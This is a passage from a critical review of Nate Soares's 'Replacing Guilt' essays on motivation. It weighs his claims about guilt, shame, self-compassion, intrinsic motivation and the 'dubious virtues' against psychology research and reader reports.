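Soares also argues for dropping the regret because people often blame themselves for failing to do things they couldn't have done. In *Not yet gods*, Soares (2015) points out that nobody feels guilty for failing to cure Alzheimer's disease by snapping their fingers, yet many feel guilty for failing to drop an old habit without any practice. They think they "could have" stopped between episodes. He thinks people overestimate their control over their own minds, though he doesn't deny free will, and he tells them to help "the monkey" instead of berating it.

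In *Self compassion*, he asks readers to remember a time they felt racked with guilt, then imagine their own child in the same situation. Most would feel protective towards the child, and he wants them to try feeling the same towards themselves. He doesn't mean pity or making excuses. One of his examples is a depressed Second World War recruit who drags himself out of bed slightly too late every day and won't make it through boot camp. We can feel for the recruit and still say that he is too slow.

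"There are no 'bad people'" is about people who work to avoid "being bad". Soares says he doesn't know what that would mean, because nobody has a stone in their brain that is green if they are good and red if they are bad. People can do and want terrible things, but he thinks the useful question is what they can do next. He admits that he still suffers when he remembers harming others, which seems to conflict with his remark in the homunculus essay that he has been "immune to guilt for quite some time". Presumably he means that the memories hurt but he no longer concludes from them that he is a bad person.

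Psychologists would say that much of this essay is about shame. *The relationship between impulsivity and shame and guilt proneness* gives the usual definitions: shame is a bad feeling about oneself as a whole, and guilt is a bad feeling about something one did. Researchers have found more substance use, binge eating and aggression in shame-prone people. In guilt-prone people, they have found either no such link or less of these behaviors. *A Mediation Moderation Model between Self-Evaluative Emotions and Relapse Rate* cites a study that followed people over time and found that the guilt-prone used less alcohol and fewer other drugs as young adults.

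These findings count against rejecting all guilt, but they fit Soares's advice better than they fit his title. He keeps the punch in the gut, which is close to what psychologists call guilt. He wants to remove something closer to shame, or to guilt that has gone on too long. *Shame and Guilt-Proneness in Adolescents* summarises research suggesting that guilt about specific behaviour does little harm unless people mix it with shame, feel it about events they can't control, or have no way to make amends. The second condition is very nearly what Soares objects to in *Not yet gods*.

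Soares's readers should be careful when they move from the single lapse to the pattern. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* describes work by Conway and Peetz, who found that people tended to make up for a past wrong when they recalled it in specific terms, but tended to carry on in the same way when they recalled it abstractly. "I say yes whenever Tom invites me" is a pattern that someone can work on. "I always give in" also describes a pattern, but it is more abstract and closer to shame. Soares's insistence on concreteness helps here, provided the reader applies it to the pattern as well as to the single lapse.

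The contrast between useful guilt and harmful shame may be too simple. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* notes that the psychologists best known for drawing this contrast concluded, after studying prisoners, that some shame is better than no self-critical emotion at all. They limited this conclusion to "extreme populations", but the paper questions why it shouldn't apply to everyone.

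There is better support for self-compassion, at least as a way to feel better. *Testing a Self-Compassion Intervention Among Job Seekers* reports that a self-compassion exercise improved job seekers' moods by making them less self-critical. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people who wrote about a personal weakness from an understanding point of view ended up more self-compassionate than people who wrote about a hobby or things they were proud of. *Does self-compassion help to deal with dietary lapses* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found a correlation of only .15 between self-compassion and better feelings (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). These results bear on Soares's charge that guilt is unhealthy, but they provide little evidence about whether people who are kind to themselves get more done.

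### Whether wanting works better than guilt

Soares says intrinsic motivation is "just straight up more effective" than guilt, and cites "some relevant experience" of his own as support. None of the studies of guilt, self-compassion or motivation tested his series. The nearest evidence comes from self-determination theory, a school of psychology that sorts people's reasons for acting by how much those reasons are their own.

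Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, pooled 124 samples of workers surveyed about why they do their jobs. Guilt falls under "introjected" motivation, which means putting pressure on oneself. Soares's "intrinsic" motivation is closest to what psychologists call "identified" motivation, which means working because the work seems important. The table shows how each kind of motivation correlates with performance and burnout.

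| Reason for working | Psychologists' term | Performance | Burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is enjoyable | Intrinsic | .36 | −.40 |
| The work is important | Identified | .43 | −.25 |
| To avoid guilt or shame, or to feel proud | Introjected | .28 | .08 |
| Pay, or pressure from others | External | .04 | .08 |
| No real reason | Amotivation | −.28 | .44 |

This supports Soares's argument. People who work because they find the work important perform best, even better than those who enjoy it, and they burn out less than people who pressure themselves. But these introjected workers also do fairly well, and the figure of .28 would be surprising if guilt were as self-defeating as he believes.

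Pride may be part of the explanation. Most of the questionnaires mix items about avoiding guilt with items about feeling proud or being "a winner", so the .28 isn't a figure for guilt alone. For burnout, Van den Broeck and colleagues found a correlation of .37 on questionnaires that covered only avoiding bad feelings, compared with .06 on mixed ones. But the .37 comes from just six samples, and the questionnaire behind it has items about students and schools, so it may mostly describe teachers. They found no such difference for distress, and they didn't make a similar comparison for performance, which would test Soares's claim most directly.

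The figures also can't show what causes what. Exhausted people may fall back on guilt because they have stopped caring about the job. Workers who find their work important also tend to pressure themselves (the two correlate at .54), so many people have both motives. Soares treats guilt as something to replace, but some of the best workers in these samples may be motivated by both.

The pattern looks similar among students. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 344 samples with 223,209 participants, found that students who valued their studies were especially likely to persist, and that those with introjected motives were also more likely to persist. The effects of introjection are small in newer work. *The psychological pathways to maritime English motivation* (2026) found that it slightly worsened learning, with a standardised effect of −0.07, and *Modeling Dropout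 Intentions in Sports Teams* (2026) found no significant link with athletes' intentions to quit.

The result most awkward for Soares comes from *Empathy, Guilt Proneness, and Gender*. In the study it describes, guilt-prone people were willing to give more time than others to a tedious task that helped a charity. Many of his readers spend their days on dull work for a good cause. He could reply that guilt-prone people may care more about others, and that an hour of tedium is no guide to a ten-year career. Both replies are reasonable, but neither provides evidence that the same people would have given as much time without guilt.

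On the whole, the research suggests that Soares is right about which motive is better but overstates how bad guilt is. It also suggests a risk in following only half of his advice, by giving up guilt without finding another reason to act. In Van den Broeck and colleagues' figures, workers with no real reason to work do worst, and they burn out more than those who drive themselves with guilt or pride. People who work only out of guilt would need to find another reason if they lost the guilt, whereas those who also find their job important already have one.

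## What takes the place of guilt

By the end of the third arc, three people had told Soares he had broken their motivation. One cared less about their work, another could no longer force themselves to work, and the third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves. In "Residing in the mortal realm", Soares says he partly intended this, because he thinks guilt does harm in the long run. But he had promised to replace guilt, and these three had nothing to put in its place.

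Soares thinks many people have never needed a drive of their own. They meet their obligations at school, then at work, then to a spouse and children, and they never have to ask why. Someone who drops their obligations loses this supply of things to do, and often doesn't find an inspiring goal of their own. Soares can't give them one, because they would then be "supposed to" pursue it. So he spends the last two arcs describing a way of looking at the world that he hopes will make guilt seem foreign.

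### Looking at a bad world

Soares gets much of his drive from seeing how bad things are. Since this could easily lead to despair, he starts the fourth arc with "Being unable to despair". He says many people think they can always choose to do nothing, for instance by staying in bed and ignoring their email. He wants them to see staying in bed as one more response to the situation, with its own merits and flaws. Sometimes it is the best response, because they need to recover. He accepts that people will still feel helpless at times and asks only that they carry on afterwards.

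In "See the dark world", Soares introduces the word "tolerification" for inventing reasons why something bad is acceptable. In one example, Carol gives to her local church and decides that nobody could expect more of her, so she needn't worry about children suffering abroad. In another, Dave fails a job interview and tells his friends that the interviewers were biased and asked stupid questions. This makes him feel better, but he may be no better prepared for the next interview.

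Soares suggests a "what if" question. Dave can ask what he would do if he lacked the skill for the job, without having to admit that he lacks it. He might practise, change careers, or apply for many jobs knowing that most employers will turn him down. Once he has a plan, the possibility is easier to face. This is good advice even if Dave is right about the interviewers, though he should also ask what he would do if they really were biased, since some interviewers are and more practice won't help with those.

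When Soares refuses to explain a bad thing away, he feels a growing wish to change it, and he wants this resolve to replace guilt. He invites readers to see whether the same happens to them but doesn't promise that it will. He accepts that someone might honestly answer the "what if" question by moving to a cabin in the woods.

### Bad options and failure

People who look at large problems this way will often dislike all their options. In "Choose without suffering", Eve's manager tells her at the last minute to get up at five and travel to an event a few hours away, or lose her job. Soares thinks her frustration could be useful at first, because it might make her look for a third option or bring other people to her aid. Once she is sure there is no third option, he sees nothing to gain from more suffering. He thinks she should then compare her options with each other rather than with what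 she thinks she ought to have been offered. Similarly, someone fighting poverty may know that a million people will die of preventable diseases whatever they do, but can still choose the action that saves the most lives.

"The best you can" is for people who can't act until they are sure they are doing the right thing. Soares tells them to look for the best action they can find in the next five minutes, which may be to learn more. He also removes perfection as a standard by pointing out that a hundred billion people have already died, so nobody can hope for a perfect score.

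"Have no excuses" comes closest to bringing guilt back. At school, Soares noticed that many classmates put their effort into preparing excuses for failure, and he resolved never to excuse his own. If you miss a deadline because you fell ill, he wants you to ask why you left no slack in the plan, since people do fall ill. You can then say that you weren't good enough and, if it's true, that you will do better. But he allows someone who loses a good bet, such as one that pays a million dollars nine times out of ten and otherwise costs ten thousand, to say they would take it again.

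Soares extends this to a person who stayed in an abusive relationship for three years. Their friends tell them there was nothing they could have done, and he calls such excuses "toxic" because they take away the person's power to act differently next time. But the friends may be right, because leaving may have been psychologically impossible at the time, and Soares himself argues in the third arc that people shouldn't blame themselves for failing to do the psychologically impossible. The person can still learn to spot the warning signs without deciding that they could have left earlier. Soares does advise readers motivated by guilt or shame to consider ignoring the essay, but that includes most of the people he is writing for, at least until his earlier advice has worked.

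"Come to your terms" is about failures that people can't bear to think about. A friend of Soares's was teaching themselves new skills for a drastic career change, with no safety net, and had panic attacks at the thought of failing. Soares recommends picturing the worst case in detail, without telling yourself that it would be fine or that you would cope, and then deciding whether the risk is worth taking. Until you do this, he argues, the outcome has infinite weight in your decisions, much like an unexamined "should".

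Soares did this himself at 18, when fear of ruining his life was keeping him from ambitious plans. He pictured himself as a bitter old man with little money and no respect, and decided the risk was worth taking. After that, the fear no longer held him back. Years later he repeated the exercise after a conversation at work that he thought had a small chance of affecting the future of humanity.

His friend tried the exercise and couldn't do it. Soares believes it would have made the stress much easier to manage, and he may be right, but the friend changed careers successfully without it.

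### The beggar and the grim-o-meter

In "Transmute guilt into resolve", Soares asks readers to imagine walking past a beggar not much older than they are, who asks them for change. The sight hurts, and most people have some way of stopping the pain. Some pretend not to hear, say they have no cash, hand over a few coins, or blame the voters of the wrong party. Others feel guilty, and Soares thinks they too are avoiding the pain, because guilt is easier to bear.

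Soares tells readers who feel pain as they walk past a beggar to notice the impulse to make it stop, resist it, and stay with the pain. He says they shouldn't even tell themselves that their money would do more good abroad, which may be true but at that moment is another way of making the pain stop. They should remember that the beggar is worth helping, and that they are walking on because too many other things need doing first. He wants them to imagine a future civilisation that would move the stars to prevent such suffering, and to treat the pain as a reason to work towards it. He keeps guilt as a reminder for people who do nothing, but recommends that those already doing what they can feel anger at a broken world and resolve to fix it.

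The exercise doesn't help the beggar, since a reader who had already decided to give elsewhere would have walked on anyway, and it makes walking on more painful for the reader. It is worthwhile only if the pain makes them better at the work they have chosen or keeps them at it for longer. Soares offers his own case as evidence that it does, writing that "for me, at least" this drive is more robust than guilt. He also says there are dozens of chances to practise every day, which could be far too many for someone already overwhelmed by other people's suffering.

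"Detach the grim-o-meter" offers such a reader some protection. Soares suspects that his readers have started to picture him with his jaw set all day. He says many people have an internal gauge of grimness that they try to match to the state of the world. When they hear about an earthquake in Nepal, they become a little grimmer, and they may feel guilty if the grimness doesn't last. But the gauge has about seven settings, "maybe twelve, on a good day", and the world has billions of people. An accurate gauge would be stuck at maximum. If they rescaled it to cover the normal range of human misery, their mood would swing with economic news from China that has little to do with their day.

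Soares thinks mood should suit the task at hand. People need to be grimmer when their work gets harder, and less grim when they have a chance to rest. They can look at what is wrong with the world, feel resolved to change it, and then go on a picnic.

This advice makes the rest of the fourth arc much easier to live with, but Soares explains why to detach the gauge better than he explains how. One reader who was struggling to do it asked for help on LessWrong. Somebody replied with much the same advice they would give for procrastination, which was to choose something to do other than feeling sad, start it as soon as you are free, and perhaps put a to-do list on the wall. They also suggested looking for a hidden belief that feeling bad about a problem helps to solve it, when it may only be a way of showing other people that you care. Another person recommended working to improve the world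 and taking consolation in knowing that you are doing all you can, but this would be little help to scrupulous readers, who seldom believe that they are.

Soares ends the arc by distinguishing despair from meaninglessness. He argues that nobody would despair at a dead and empty universe, so anyone who despairs at ours must see something in it worth saving.

### Trying and confidence

The fifth arc is about turning resolve into action, since someone can be full of resolve and still get nothing done. It begins with a fencing lesson in "Stop trying to try and try". Soares recalls that a friend home from college handed him a sabre and, after they had crossed swords a few times, told him the goal was to hit his friend, not the sword. People who are trying to try make the same mistake when they do things that look like an attempt but lose sight of the result.

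In "There is no try", Soares suggests refusing to use the word "try" for a few weeks. He wants people to notice when they are taking intelligent, concrete steps and when they are only waiting until they can safely say "well I tried". *An unofficial Replacing Guilt tier list*, a reader's ranking of the essays, quotes his advice to describe one's actions in finer detail instead of replacing "try" with a synonym. A student who is "trying to solve a maths problem" can give up and say they tried. If the student has to say "I'm working through a simpler case", and the simpler case doesn't help, they have failed at one step and can look for another.

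In the more modest "Obvious advice", Soares wonders how successful people would be if they simply did all the obvious things in pursuit of their goals. In "The art of response", he attributes much of his skill at maths, programming and running non-profits to having sane responses ready when a new obstacle appears. The advice in these two essays requires little passion, so it could be useful to someone who doesn't feel resolved yet.

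Soares gives more weight to what he calls "confidence all the way up", which means believing in your abilities without being too sure of anything in particular. It lets him try new things while others stand aside and complain about the uncertainty, and it helps him treat repeated failures as data. He estimates that eight of the ten most competent people he has met have some version of it. He doesn't say how many less competent people have it, and the eight may be confident because they have succeeded.

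### The three dubious virtues

Of the "dubious virtues", desperation is the one whose value depends most plainly on its target. Soares warns that visible desperation towards other people can strain relationships and put you in a bad social position, but he says desperation towards a goal is "vital for a guilt-free intrinsic drive".

Desperation can also wear people out. In *Desperation Hamster Wheels*, Ross (2020) describes feeling desperate to have an impact in her first few jobs. One Saturday she sat in a coffee shop with a book about biosafety that she found interesting, but she was so worn out that she had to force herself through each page. She thought she would be a failure if she didn't do this excellently. Soares could answer that she was desperate not to be a failure, which is different from being desperate for a result. The distinction is real, but someone in her position might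 have trouble telling which of the two was driving them.

Soares uses "recklessness" to mean committing fully to the best path you can see, and changing course as soon as a better one appears. He warns against recklessness that comes from anger, from friends egging each other on, or from the self-destructiveness of people who have stopped caring. As president of a student entrepreneurship club, he met excited founders who thought they were about to build the next Facebook, and competent programmers who knew the odds too well to commit to their ideas. He expected both groups to fail. He wants people to combine the programmers' realism with the founders' commitment, and sees no reason to try less hard because the odds are low.

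Soares also gives this answer to readers who follow his advice, give up their guilt and find that they are happy to let the days slip by. He tells them to find a new drive instead of going back to the old one, saying "You are not made of glass". This advice is risky, because research on motivation finds that people with no reason to work do badly, and Soares tells readers in a fragile state to consider disregarding the essay.

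Defiance is a reflexive refusal to accept a bad state of affairs. Soares's example is a child who is told to finish their broccoli and chews it with their mouth open. He sees virtue in the child's decision not to be pushed around, which comes before the rude chewing. People may direct their defiance at other people, so he suggests aiming it at states of the world, such as death. He used to say that he was about 90 per cent "defiance-fueled", and he calls defiance a keystone of his motivation, but he admits that he doesn't know how to teach it. A reader without the reflex may therefore understand the essay and be no more motivated than before.

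These virtues are in tension with Soares's earlier advice about pace. In the third arc he tells people to stop before they are exhausted, but in "Recklessness" he admires a "fugue state" in which founders work feverishly for fourteen hours a day. One could reconcile the two by treating recklessness as how fully you commit to a plan and pace as how many hours you spend on it, but Soares's own picture of commitment includes the fourteen hours. He also tells readers to push on and fix whatever breaks along the way, though exhaustion can take a long time to fix. His warning to fragile readers may miss the people who most need it, since those who overwork don't always think of themselves as fragile.

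### Measured by what happens

In "How we will be measured", Soares argues that only what actually happens counts, and that nobody will judge us by how many moments we spent working as hard as we could, whether we were good or bad inside, or how good our excuses were. People may want different outcomes, such as a happy life for themselves, children who never have to debase themselves to survive, or flourishing civilisations in the far future. He thinks people often lose track of these aims because they are competing with their neighbours, meeting someone else's expectations or getting even with somebody who slighted them.

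This could be a great relief to someone who works until they drop in order to feel virtuous. They get no credit for exhausting themselves, and they can rest without losing anything if it helps them get more done over the year.

A scrupulous person may find the standard harsher than the one it replaces. Someone judged on effort can at least say that they did their best, but results also depend on luck, so a doctor who gives the right treatment can still lose the patient. Even good results could have been better. A reader who takes "measured" to mean that they personally are being graded therefore has no excuse for a bad result and no level that counts as good enough.

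Soares can avoid this by separating the value of a result from the quality of the choice that led to it, as he does for the million-dollar bet, where the loser can stand by the decision. People can also follow his rule of taking the most promising action and still get a bad result through bad luck. The doctor can therefore wish that the patient had lived and still think the treatment was right. But "you will be measured only by what actually happens" is a poor summary of that view, because "you" and "measured" can both lead readers to grade themselves. Readers will probably take it as he intends if they have absorbed "There are no 'bad people'", but otherwise it may give them a new reason to feel guilty.

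### What readers report

Some readers have adapted Soares's approach. *The virtue of determination*, a LessWrong essay, says that none of the three dubious virtues fits its author's motivation neatly, and offers determination instead. Its author imagines people in the far future looking back at us. They probably won't blame anyone, but the author would rather resemble a ten-year-old who can make plans than a five-year-old who trips over their own feet. The essay also describes a steady push towards what one cares about, and warmth towards others making the same effort. This determination eventually becomes "a kind of rest in motion", a phrase from Soares's third arc. That is easier to reconcile with a sustainable pace than fourteen-hour days are, although the essay also quotes Bruce Lee's much less sustainable advice to keep exceeding one's level even "if it kills you".

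Other readers recommend the series. In *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, Akash thinks that nearly everyone he knows should spend five minutes finding out whether the series might help them, and that at least a fifth of them should read all of it. *Half Monkey, Half God*, a favourable summary of the third arc, calls intrinsic motivation healthier and more effective than guilt.

These accounts are anecdotes, as are those of the three people with broken motivation and the reader who couldn't detach their grim-o-meter. Most people who summarise or rate the book have finished it, and some didn't have a problem with guilt to begin with. One listener who summarised the audiobook for LessWrong found it excellent and full of advice on motivation, but wouldn't claim to suffer from chronic guilt.
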